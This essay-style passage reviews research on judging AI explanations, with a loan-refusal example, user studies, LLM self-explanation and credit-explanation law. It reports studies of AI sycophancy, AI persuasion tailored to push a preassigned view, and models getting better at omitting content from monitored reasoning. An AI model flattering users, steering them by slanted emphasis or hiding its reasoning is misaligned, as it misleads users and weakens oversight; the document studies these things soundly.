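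Plausibility requires a human judgement for comparison. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) is a framework by staff of the US Food and Drug Administration for medical devices that use AI. It measured plausibility for a program that finds lesions in mammograms, comparing two methods of making heatmaps on 150 synthetic images, half of which contained a lesion in a known place. The brightest area overlapped the lesion much more with Ablation CAM than with Eigen CAM.

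The overlap shows that a heatmap highlights the area a radiologist would expect, but not that the program used that area. If the program had reacted to a mark in the corner, an accurate heatmap would score badly and an inaccurate one might score well. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) describes four possibilities, since the model and the explanation method may each be sound or flawed. According to the paper, judging a heatmap by how sensible it looks leads to the right conclusion only when both are sound.

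To find out whether an omission matters, the checker could ask the applicant what she concludes from the letter, show her the facts it left out, and ask again. A related test, *counterfactual simulatability*, measures whether an explanation helps people predict what the model would do with a different input. After reading about her time in employment, the applicant might wrongly predict that paying off her debt would have made no difference. Both methods are limited because someone has to choose which omitted facts to show her or which predictions to ask for, and there are far too many to try them all.

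The most direct way to test whether an explanation helps explainees with their own task is to compare people who received it with similar people who did not. Harding and colleagues define an explanation's goodness similarly, as the reward the explainee gains by having it. The test is slow, because the bank would have to wait until the spring, and false letters can pass it. It also works only if the task really is the explainee's. If the checker instead asked applicants to name the main reason for their refusal, the letter about time in employment would get a perfect score.

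### From real tasks to scorecards

In 2017 the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim set out three levels of evaluation, which researchers still use as a starting point:

- *application-grounded*: real users do the real task, such as reapplying for a loan;
- *human-grounded*: people do a simplified task, such as guessing whether the bank would approve an imaginary applicant;
- *functionally grounded*: nobody takes part, and researchers calculate a score that stands in for quality, such as the number of reasons in a letter.

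Each level takes fewer resources than the one before and is further from the explanation's purpose. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, point out that the scheme leaves open how to design a simplified task that captures what matters in the real one. They cite a 2020 experiment in which people's success at guessing a model's output poorly predicted how well an explanation would help them make a real decision.

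Research on functionally grounded measures, which assess explanations without human participants, has grown greatly. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications on such measures and sorted the measures into 41 groups. Their review also classifies them by seven desirable properties: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. None of these properties concerns the question somebody asked. The review deliberately leaves out studies with people, although Dembinsky and colleagues still consider them the best way to find out whether explanations help. The catalogue should make methods easier to compare, but a designer with 41 kinds of measure to choose from can also report the ones on which a favourite method does well.

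Lago and colleagues judge an explanation by whether it stays much the same when the input changes slightly (consistency), matches expert judgement (plausibility), reflects how the model works (fidelity) and improves the user's performance (usefulness). They also propose that every explanation method come with a card describing its intended audience and task, its limitations and the cases where it fails.

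When Lago and colleagues tried the framework on the mammograms, rotating the image or lowering the radiation dose noticeably changed the heatmaps, even though the program's accuracy stayed stable. That is a useful warning to a radiologist. But the trial tested only consistency, plausibility and fidelity, not usefulness, which would have required doctors. The card has a similar limit, because a manufacturer that fills it in discloses its choice of context without having to show that doctors would have chosen the same one.

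### The same explanation, marked for different uses

Liao and colleagues also surveyed 35 specialists in explainable AI and 32 online workers with investing experience about which qualities of an explanation matter for which uses. Each specialist considered one of five applications, such as deciding on loans or diagnosing disease, while the online workers all considered an AI that helps with personal investments. Participants rated the importance of 12 qualities for each of several uses, from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). The table shows the average ratings of three qualities across both groups combined.

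| What the explanation is for | Faithfulness | Completeness | Ease of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging what the system can do | 4.10 | 3.45 | 4.24 |
| Making a decision with its help | 4.22 | 3.34 | 4.07 |
| Adjusting how it behaves | 4.31 | 3.76 | 3.72 |
| Learning about the subject | 4.24 | 4.04 | 4.19 |
| Auditing it | 4.66 | 4.28 | 3.60 |

The specialists' ratings depended significantly on what the explanation was used for, but not on the application area. So a doctor and a loan officer who are both making decisions may want similar things from an explanation, while a loan officer and an auditor at the same bank may want different things.

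Across all uses, participants gave the highest ratings to faithfulness (4.31), openness about the explanation's own limits (4.27) and information about how certain the AI is (4.20). Liao and colleagues note that few existing methods provide the last two. Participants rated new or surprising information lowest (2.93), which fits poorly with theories that require an explanation to add to what the explainee knows. The two groups disagreed on some points, with online workers caring more than specialists about having explanations tailored to them (3.88 against 3.14).

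These are opinions about imagined situations from a small sample, so they don't show which explanations would actually help. Liao and colleagues nevertheless suggest using the ratings as weights. Suppose a one-sentence letter gets 5 for ease of understanding and 1 for completeness, the bank's whole file gets the reverse, and the two are equal in every other way. On these two qualities, the letter wins as an aid to decisions:

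- letter: 5 × 4.07 + 1 × 3.34 = 23.69
- file: 1 × 4.07 + 5 × 3.34 = 20.77

For an audit, the file scores higher, at 25.00 to 22.28. Liao and colleagues intend such calculations to warn people against using a method where it scores badly. But a designer who has already built something could use the same calculation to find the purpose for which it scores best, then claim to have built it for that purpose.

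*Explanation for Whom?* (2026) responds to this problem by proposing that designers change what they produce. It describes a developer and a regulator who both read the same feature-attribution plot carefully and disagree about whether it explains anything. Checking that the plot is faithful, simple and stable would not settle the matter, because those properties concern how the plot relates to the model, while the developer and regulator disagree about whether it answers their questions.

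The paper proposes *hospitality*, a property of the record of a decision, rather than a better plot or a separate plot for each audience. A hospitable record contains answers to several legitimate questions about the same case, labels each answer with its question, and leaves the differences between the answers visible. At the bank, such a record might show that the applicant's time in her job counted most against her when she is compared with the average applicant, that her debt counted most when she is compared with people who only just passed, and that she would have got the loan with a debt of 4 thousand.

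A bank that kept such records would find it harder to avoid scrutiny by offering only one convenient comparison. But somebody still has to decide which questions are legitimate, and a bank that discriminates against women would have a motive to leave out "Would you have approved a man with the same figures?"

In *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026) start from counterfactual explanations and argue that the quality of an explanation also depends on how strongly the explainee already believes each fact the explainer could offer. An applicant who doesn't know that the bank counts years in a job needs to be told, while one who used to work at the bank may only need the pass mark.

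If this is right, no designer can certify a single letter for all applicants, because two applicants with identical files may believe different things. Mahon and colleagues argue that their definition also helps show why language models' outputs are so hard to explain well. One reason may be that almost any phrase in a long prompt could have affected the output, and the explainer rarely knows what the user believes about each phrase.

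### Better decisions or just more reliance?

Several recent experiments tested whether explanations help people make better decisions with AI or only make them follow the AI more often. Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to make 20 predictions each, either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Three quarters also saw an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

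The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People who saw neutral explanations followed the model significantly more often than people who saw none, and much of this increase seemed to come from cases where the model was wrong. The share of participants who did better than the model was 30% without explanations, 31% with neutral explanations, and 23% and 24% with the two persuasive styles, although these differences were too small to be conclusive.

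Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation. Twenty-seven people solved puzzles in which they had to find the missing piece of a visual pattern. They answered once alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, while their confidence on a five-point scale barely changed, from 3.66 to 3.61. Seeing the explanation then raised their confidence to 3.81 but did not improve their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

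Explanations did much better in another of their experiments, which used logic questions from the American law school admission test. Eighty people each answered ten questions with help from an AI that was right on six.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed it when right | Corrected it when wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
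| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People who saw the language model's explanations scored 24 points higher than people who saw only the answer. About 16 of those points came from following right answers more often, and the other 8 from correcting more wrong ones. They also did better than the AI, which scored 60%. One possible reason is that readers can check a written argument against the question step by step, which is harder with a verbal description of a visual pattern. But each group had only 20 people, and even with the best explanations they left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

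In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, which is not a significant difference. The paper rightly warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

That mistake is easy to make. Suppose people choose between two options, and an explanation makes them follow the AI 5 percentage points more often whether it is right or wrong. If the AI is right 90% of the time, their accuracy rises by 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 4 points. If it is right 60% of the time, accuracy rises by 1 point, and if it is right 40% of the time, accuracy falls by 1 point. The explanation contains no clue about when to trust the AI, but a designer can make it look helpful by testing it on cases where the AI is usually right.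 Studies should therefore report separately how people respond to right and wrong advice, as these experiments do.

The choice of participants also affects the result. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people gave an answer, saw an AI's suggestion with an explanation, and could then switch. When the suggestion was wrong and came with a written explanation, people with no experience of AI switched to it 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people with experience. Bar charts misled the experienced group more often than any other format (59.0%). A designer who tested written explanations only on colleagues would get a reassuring result that didn't apply to most customers.

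Asking people how they feel cannot replace these measurements. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their decisions at 5.78 out of 7 when they saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, 5.70 when they saw an explanation of its verdict and 5.78 when they saw neither. Neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI differed significantly between these conditions.

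### When the model explains itself

If the bank uses a language model, the applicant can ask it for its reasons. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that the reply is not an explanation. When a user asks why a model gave some output, the model runs again and produces new text, word by word. Sarkar argues that this text can't reflect the training data, weights or activations behind the first output if the model has no access to them. He calls such texts *exoplanations*, because they come from outside the process they seem to describe. His example of the danger is the New York lawyers who submitted court cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real.

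*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) answers this kind of criticism by pointing out that people don't report their neural activity either. Someone who asks "Why did you say that?" usually wants a justification that makes sense given the subject. Sarkar largely agrees about people, and he thinks exoplanations can help users think critically if they come with a clear disclaimer. But a sensible justification isn't enough for the refused applicant, because it may have nothing to do with why they were refused.

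In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) judge explanations of a model's behaviour by whether they predict the effect of changing the prompt. In one case, Google's model Gemma misdescribed a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When an AI investigator renamed the function's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30. This is strong evidence that the original names had misled the model.

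Karvonen and colleagues also asked a second AI to predict whether such changes would matter, using three tools that describe a model's internal activity. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their output almost always mentioned both the feature that the investigator had changed and the behaviour in question, but hardly ever connected them. One tool's output explicitly named the feature as a cause of the behaviour for only 0.6% of the changes that made a difference. The tools selected relevant facts but left out the relation between them that the question was about.

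Models' own explanations do somewhat better on tests of this kind. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), one model read another's explanation and predicted how the other would answer a related question. The explanations improved the predictions for every model tested, and the paper concludes that they contain information about the model that an outside observer lacks. This counts against Sarkar's claim that a model's explanation can't reflect the process behind its output. A model explaining its output still has the weights that produced it, so it may respond to the same features even without a record of what it did before.

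But better than nothing is a low standard. Mayne, summarising a 2025 paper, reports that language models can't reliably describe a change to their input that would have changed their decision, which is what the applicant wants to know. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models describe such changes more faithfully. It also found that prompts that guided the model with a rationale led to smaller changes that matched human judgement more closely but were less faithful. A designer who preferred the more natural-looking explanations would therefore have chosen the less faithful ones.

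According to *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), explanations help people predict a model's behavior, but how much they help in a test depends on which altered questions the researchers choose. Monitoring the model's written reasoning instead may become less reliable. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that recent models are better than earlier ones at omitting specified content from their reasoning when told to.

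### Assurance and persuasion

Some AI safety researchers distinguish between assuring people that a model has some property and persuading them of it. Assurance requires truthful evidence that the model has the property, while persuasion only requires that people believe it does. Designers can persuade people without intending to. If they keep the explanation methods that produce convincing pictures and drop those that produce odd ones, they will end up with persuasive methods, whether or not the pictures reflect the model.

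A good test of an explanation is whether it would have changed if the model had been different. Suppose the bank stopped counting years in a job, but its program still sent people letters saying that their time in employment was the main reason for the decision. The letters would be just as convincing as before, so they were never good evidence about the rule. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) similarly requires that claims about how a model works be open to disproof. It cites an earlier criticism that heatmaps often help researchers build intuitions without giving them anything definite to test.

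An explanation can also contain accurate information and still mainly persuade. In the study by Marusich and colleagues, the explanations supported whatever the model had predicted, and people followed the model more often without becoming more accurate. An explanation that assured people rather than persuading them would have made them more willing to follow the model when it was right than when it was wrong.

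### Taking the choice away from the designer

The most direct remedy is for someone else to choose the question, the explainees and the measure of success before the designer decides what to write. At the bank, the checker could ask a sample of refused applicants what they want to know. If most want to know how to get a loan, the checker could show them the letters, ask each applicant to name a change that would have got her the loan, and test the answers against the scoring rule. This would take days instead of months and would immediately reveal the flaw in the letter about time in employment.

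The remedy has two weaknesses. Designers will write letters to pass the test, so every letter may soon mention one change and nothing else. A sample can also show only what most applicants want, so someone with an unusual question will still get the standard answer unless she can ask for more.

Varying the context is a good way to catch explanations that work only under one set of choices. The checker could recalculate the main reason with all four baselines and, if it changed, require any statement of "the main reason" to include the comparison. She could also test the explanation on people with no experience of AI, and in cases where the model is wrong. But an explanation can fail in some contexts without being faulty. The engineer's running total would baffle most applicants, and that is no reason to withdraw it. The variations should cover the people who will receive the explanation and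 how they are likely to use it.

The easiest remedy is to disclose what the designer left out. The letter could read, "Compared with our average applicant, your time in employment counted most against you. A higher income or a lower debt could also have got you the loan." This breaks the designer's twenty-word limit, but it corrects the applicant's false belief that her debt didn't matter. People in the survey by Liao and colleagues also gave high ratings to openness about an explanation's limits.

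Disclosure depends on good records. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) points out that nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that was never recorded, so the bank would have to store its choice of baseline along with the decision. Disclosure is also a selection of facts. A bank that wanted to mislead could admit to ten harmless omissions and leave out the important one, which would be harder to notice in a longer list. Disclosure therefore works best once an independent checker has set the question the explanation must answer. If the checker has established that applicants want a loan by the spring, the bank can't reasonably treat their debts as a minor detail.

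## Can the explainee, or the law, set the context instead?

An independent checker can decide which test the bank's letters must pass, but the bank still writes the letters, and each applicant gets whatever suits most applicants. An applicant could take more of the choice of facts from the designer by asking questions until she has the facts she wants. Legislators could also take some of that choice by requiring the bank to tell certain facts to everyone it refuses.

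### Building an explanation together

Katharina Rohlfing and colleagues argued in 2021 that explainer and explainee build an explanation together, a process they call *co-construction*. They think the gap in the explainee's knowledge often takes shape only during the conversation, as the two work out what needs explaining. People often assume instead that the gap is fixed, and that the explainer identifies and fills it.

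Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, describe the two activities this involves. *Monitoring* means finding out what the other person currently understands, for instance by asking a question. *Scaffolding* means adjusting the help to fit. In Rohlfing and colleagues' formal account of the explainer's side, the explainee's current understanding, C, is hidden from the explainer, who estimates it as M(C) from the explainee's questions and reactions. The explainer compares this estimate with G, what they want the explainee to understand, and says whatever should reduce the difference. C, M(C) and G can all change at every turn.

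In an experiment by Clark and Krych, pairs of people made eight times as many errors when neither partner could monitor the other. Their task was not an explanation, though, so the benefit of monitoring may be smaller for explanations.

Suppose the refused applicant can talk to a clerk, who tells her that her time in the job counted most against her. She asks why her sister got a loan after only a year in a job. The contrast is now her sister rather than the average applicant, so the answer changes from time in the job to debt. The clerk may have no right to open her sister's file, but the applicant can tell him what her sister earns and owes.

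She can also add facts that the bank doesn't have. If she mentions that she will get a raise of 6 thousand before the spring, the clerk can work out that paying off 10 thousand of her debt will then be enough, because 46 − 10 + 4 = 40. The bank could not have told her this in a letter. Her questions and remarks have changed which facts are available, as well as which ones are selected.

A conversation can also reveal what kind of understanding the applicant wants. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes *comprehension* (knowing that something is so) from *enabledness* (knowing how to do something), either of which can be shallow or deep. Its example is a short computer program that prints the song about 99 bottles on a wall. Someone with shallow comprehension knows that it prints the song, while someone with deep comprehension may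 notice that it will eventually print "1 bottles". Shallow enabledness is enough to make the song start at 77, but correcting the grammar takes deep enabledness. The applicant mostly wants to know how to get a loan, so a clerk who makes sure she can recite the scoring rule may not have helped her.

### What a conversational system has to track

Liu, Li and Briskin (2026), in *Contextualized Dynamic Explanations*, set out what a program would need in order to explain in this way. Theirs is a proposal for future research, not a working system. In one of their examples, a journalist wants to explain a finding that coffee may reduce the risk of type 2 diabetes. General readers would learn that compounds in coffee may help the body use insulin, health professionals would learn how large the effect is, and researchers would get the details of the method. Any of them could then ask for more, such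 as what insulin does. Since nobody can foresee every question, the program has to produce its answers as it goes, while keeping track of

- the audience, meaning what this person knows, believes and wants, which it revises during the conversation;
- the goal, which includes the claim to explain, the order of presentation and a way to tell whether the explanation has worked;
- the type of response that each question needs, such as evidence, background, an analogy or a simulation, and where to find the material for it;
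- progress, meaning how much the person has understood so far.

Liu and colleagues say that current chatbots' memory features are not enough to track a user's understanding, because they may not separate what she knows from what she misunderstands. Her progress is also hard to track. A program can guess at it from her questions, which may reveal too little, or test her, which interrupts the conversation.

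In this design, the communicator still sets the goal and the target audience in advance. If someone asks about a related but different topic, the program should treat the question as out of scope and steer her back. That is reasonable for an article about coffee. But if a bank set the goal as explaining why time in employment matters, the program could treat an applicant's question about debt as a digression. The applicant could influence how the program explained the bank's chosen topic, but couldn't change the topic.

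### Does conversation improve understanding?

Early work with language models tailored single explanations. In *Situated Natural Language Explanations*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had models explain why an online shop had shown customers a product they hadn't searched for, such as a helmet when they searched for a bike. The prompts described the customer's situation or the kind of explanation that would suit it. For example, a hurried customer might get a general reason, while a careful customer might get more detail.

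Human annotators preferred the tailored explanations to untailored ones. But one explanation for a careful customer said that the helmet was the best-selling item in its category and urged the customer to order soon. Zhu and colleagues had given the model the search, the product's name and how the two were related, but no sales figures, so the claim had no basis. The annotators' preference is evidence that tailoring makes explanations more appealing, but not that it makes them accurate.

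Fichtel and colleagues analysed whole conversations in which 277 people chatted for up to 15 minutes with Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024, about black holes, the board game Quarto! or sleep. For some participants, the model had a simple instruction to explain. For the others, it also had instructions to monitor and scaffold, with a description of how to do both.

People in the second group sent more messages (9.3 against 8.2 on average) and rated the model as more co-constructive (4.1 against 3.7 out of 5), but they did not understand the topics noticeably better. They answered 74.6% of the comprehension questions correctly, compared with 75.1% in the other group, and 69.5% of the enabledness questions, compared with 67.0%. Both groups ended up equally confident in their own understanding, which they rated about 1.3 points higher than before on a five-point scale.

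The model seems to have been better at asking questions than at using the answers. In 14 of the conversations, a participant signalled that they had not understood something. By one measure of readability, the model's explanations then became about 15% simpler for sleep and 14% simpler for black holes, but those for Quarto! became 38% more complicated. With the detailed instructions, more people did very well and more did badly. Participants who explained things back to the model tended to score slightly higher, perhaps because explaining helps people learn, or because people who already understand find it easier to explain. Newer models may well scaffold better, but the study gives reason not to judge a conversation by how attentive the explainer seems.

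In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 participants to each judge whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. After each judgment, participants saw the answer of an AI that was right 70% of the time and could change their own. One group saw no explanations. Three groups could consult several standard kinds, including feature attributions and counterfactual explanations, one through a dashboard, one through a chat with preset questions, and one through a version of that chat with added guidance on weighing the decision. The last group could ask a language model questions in their own words, and it drew on the same explanations.

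| How people got explanations | Final accuracy | Switched when only the AI was right | Held firm when only they were right | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 62% | 35% | 57% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% | 34 |
| Chat with preset questions | 67% | 60% | 23% | 52 |
| Chat with added guidance | 64% | 52% | 26% | 45 |
| Chat with a language model | 63% | 48% | 11% | 62 |

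The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but every group with explanations was significantly worse at keeping correct answers than the group without. People who talked to the language model gave up a correct answer almost nine times out of ten. They also had the poorest understanding of which features had mattered to the AI, though they spent nearly three times as long on the study as people with no explanations. He and colleagues say in their abstract that conversation can improve understanding and trust compared with a dashboard, but their tests found no significant advantage in either.

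They suspect that interactive explanations give people an illusion of understanding the system. This would fit the earlier experiments on fixed explanations, where in several cases the explanations also increased reliance without improving accuracy. But the participants were judging strangers' applications, and someone asking about her own refusal has more reason to keep asking for the fact she needs.

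### Telling people what they want to hear

A program that models what the applicant believes and wants could also use that model to please her. If she writes that her low income must have been the problem, the program may simply agree. Researchers call this *sycophancy*. According to a survey of the field, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), AI systems that give advice about personal relationships endorse people's actions more often than humans do, even when the actions are unsafe or unethical.

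*OP-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for chatbots with long-term memory, is based on the concern that access to a user's profile can make a model put agreement above correctness. It tests for three kinds of sycophancy, all of which could occur at the bank. The assistant might accept the applicant's false statement that her income was to blame, confirm her memory of a promise that no record contains, or take her side in any dispute about fairness.

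Knowing about the user doesn't always have this effect. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) linked stored user profiles to more agreement, but found no such increase from user information in GPT 5.1, one of the models it tested. It also notes that a model can personalise its answers in many ways without flattery. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) attributes sycophancy to a combination of training that rewards agreement, cues from the user and the relationship the user expects, and says it increases when people treat the AI as a companion. Few people treat a bank's assistant that way, but the bank may welcome the agreement, since a customer who hears her own theory confirmed is less likely to complain.

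The subtler danger is that an explainer who knows the explainee can choose the true reasons most likely to persuade her. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical stocks of similar merit, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. It used the same evidence for everyone, but for half the participants it framed and emphasised its arguments to suit their values and circumstances.

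People who heard tailored arguments were more likely than the others to reconsider their ranking (59.2% compared with 35.0%), and they moved further towards the AI's ranking. They noticed the tailoring and said they felt more influenced, but did not rate the AI as significantly more correct, trustworthy or likeable. Matching the AI's tone to people's personalities did not reliably change their rankings. The stocks were about equally good, so nobody was clearly worse off. But the tailoring favoured whichever ranking the AI had to defend, and a bank could use it to promote its own debt adviser.

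A similar experiment had a different result. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people about a fictional city planning a flood barrier, and about experts who recommended setting money aside for its risks. An AI then argued against the experts. For some participants it was warm, with praise and emojis, and for some it used analogies from their work or hobbies. The version with neither was the most persuasive. In every version, most people who had approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation.

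The two results may be compatible. A person's values are relevant to which shares she buys, so arguments that stress them give her better reasons by her own standards, but an analogy from her hobby gives her no reason to reject a flood budget. If that is right, tailoring most needs watching when it selects reasons, which is also when it makes an explanation useful. The flood experiment also suggests that banning personalisation would leave much of an AI's influence intact.

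The objection is therefore a good reason to test conversational explainers, but not to give up on them. A checker could give the bank's assistant the same file twice, once with a user who blames her income and once with a user who blames her debt. The assistant may reasonably start from different points, but it should describe the same rule to both users and give them the same account of what would have got them a loan. This test would catch sycophancy about facts. To catch slanted emphasis, the checker would need to look at what users decide afterwards, as Rahman and colleagues recommend, because users' ratings of the AI may not change.

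### What the law requires lenders to say

The law can set part of the context, even if a designer would prefer otherwise or the applicant doesn't know what to ask. In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender's reasons for refusing credit to "be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)". The lender may not say merely that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, so telling her only that she scored 24 and needed 40 would not be enough. Nor may it say merely that it followed its internal policies.

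The rule doesn't set how many reasons a lender must give, but the US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, says in its official commentary that "disclosure of more than four reasons is not likely to be helpful". To follow this, a lender whose model has hundreds of inputs would have to leave out nearly all of them. The CFPB also publishes sample notices, one of which only tells applicants that they have a right to request the reasons.

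These duties can also arise from a conversation. In one CFPB example, a woman asks a lender about a mortgage, and the lender tells her it would not approve one because of a bankruptcy in her record. That counts as refusing an application, so she is entitled to a notice. The same presumably holds if a chatbot tells her.

European data protection law starts from the person whose data a company uses. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions a computer makes about them without human involvement. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually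 applied" to the personal data.

The Court said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A bank in Europe that sent the applicant its entire file could therefore be breaking the law, whether or not the file counts as an explanation. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. A company that wants to protect trade secrets has to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see.

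Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people demand an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision affects them significantly and, in their view, adversely. The explanation must cover the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". Unlike the data protection rule, this right also applies when an employee makes the final decision. The organisation that uses the system must provide the explanation, so the bank could not send the applicant to the company that built it. Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's federation, notes that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. But a fixed rule with three weights, like this bank's, might not count as an AI system.

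Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU postponed many of the Act's other duties in July 2026 but did not change the general starting date, according to *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the main obligations on high-risk systems of this kind. The postponed part of the Act includes the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so a lender might argue that nobody can use Article 86 against it until that date, even though the article itself was not postponed.

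| Rule | Audience | Content | Length | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US credit rules | Applicants refused credit | Specific principal reasons | More than four reasons discouraged | Sample notices |
| EU data protection law, as the Court reads it | People subject to fully automated decisions | Procedure and principles applied to their data | Concise | Intelligible and easily accessible |
| Article 86 of the AI Act | People significantly affected by decisions based on high-risk AI | The system's role and the decision's main elements | Not fixed | "Clear and meaningful" |

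None of these rules specifies the explainee's purpose. The US rule lets lenders decide which reasons are the principal ones, and the phrase "main elements" leaves them a similar choice. The Court's suggestion comes closest to what the applicant needs for the spring, but someone still has to choose which changes to her data to tell her about.

### Who can still steer the choice, and at what cost?

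Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) observe in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* that laws often require explanations without specifying exactly what they should contain. They propose that organisations settle the details in three steps. Organisations would first identify the audience, the circumstances of use, the harm the system could do and the legal framework, then look at which technical methods are available, and finally choose an explanation in light of its costs.

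Their example is a partly self-driving car that fails to slow down for a cyclist. The driver needs to know only that the car has not recognised the cyclist and that she has to intervene. An investigator needs a detailed record of the car's decisions, which would overwhelm the driver. The law could reasonably require both explanations, but not in the same message.

Beaudouin and colleagues distinguish seven kinds of cost, and consider explanations socially useful only when the total benefits exceed the costs. This rule makes sense for society, but a bank that weighed only its own costs and benefits would probably explain too little. The bank pays to write the letters and store the records, while much of the benefit goes to applicants, including some who would use the explanation to challenge the bank.

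*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) offers designers a process built on three questions: who needs the explanation, what needs explaining and how to deliver it. It sorts people into developers, operators such as bankers, validators such as auditors, and subjects such as customers. Subjects typically know little about the technology or the field, and want to understand or contest a decision. The paper recommends counterfactual explanations for subjects, and mechanistic accounts of a model's internal parts mostly for developers.

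The process would help designers who picture every user as a colleague. But the designer still answers all three questions before any applicant has spoken. An applicant who used to work at the bank would be a subject in this scheme, although she may know the scoring rule better than the clerk does. Dhar and colleagues accept that one person can have several roles, but it would take a conversation to discover that this applicant does.

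Legal rules and conversations therefore give different people control. Under a legal duty, legislators and courts set the minimum, the lender chooses what to provide within it, and the applicant gets an explanation without having to ask a good question. The drawbacks are that she gets much the same explanation as everyone else, lenders have to keep records, and the rules may suit older models better than current ones. In a conversation, she chooses the questions, but the designer still decides which records the program can read, what it is designed to do and which topics it avoids. A conversation also requires time, some skill and information about herself that she may not want to share with a bank.

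A legal duty is more useful than a conversation when the explainer is reluctant, but less useful when the explainer is willing and doesn't know what the explainee needs. The two can also work together. Suppose the bank has told its assistant not to bring up debt, but the law makes the bank send her a notice that lists her debt among the principal reasons. She then knows to ask about it. If the assistant has access to the scoring rule and has to answer truthfully, she can mention her raise and learn that paying off 10 thousand will be enough.
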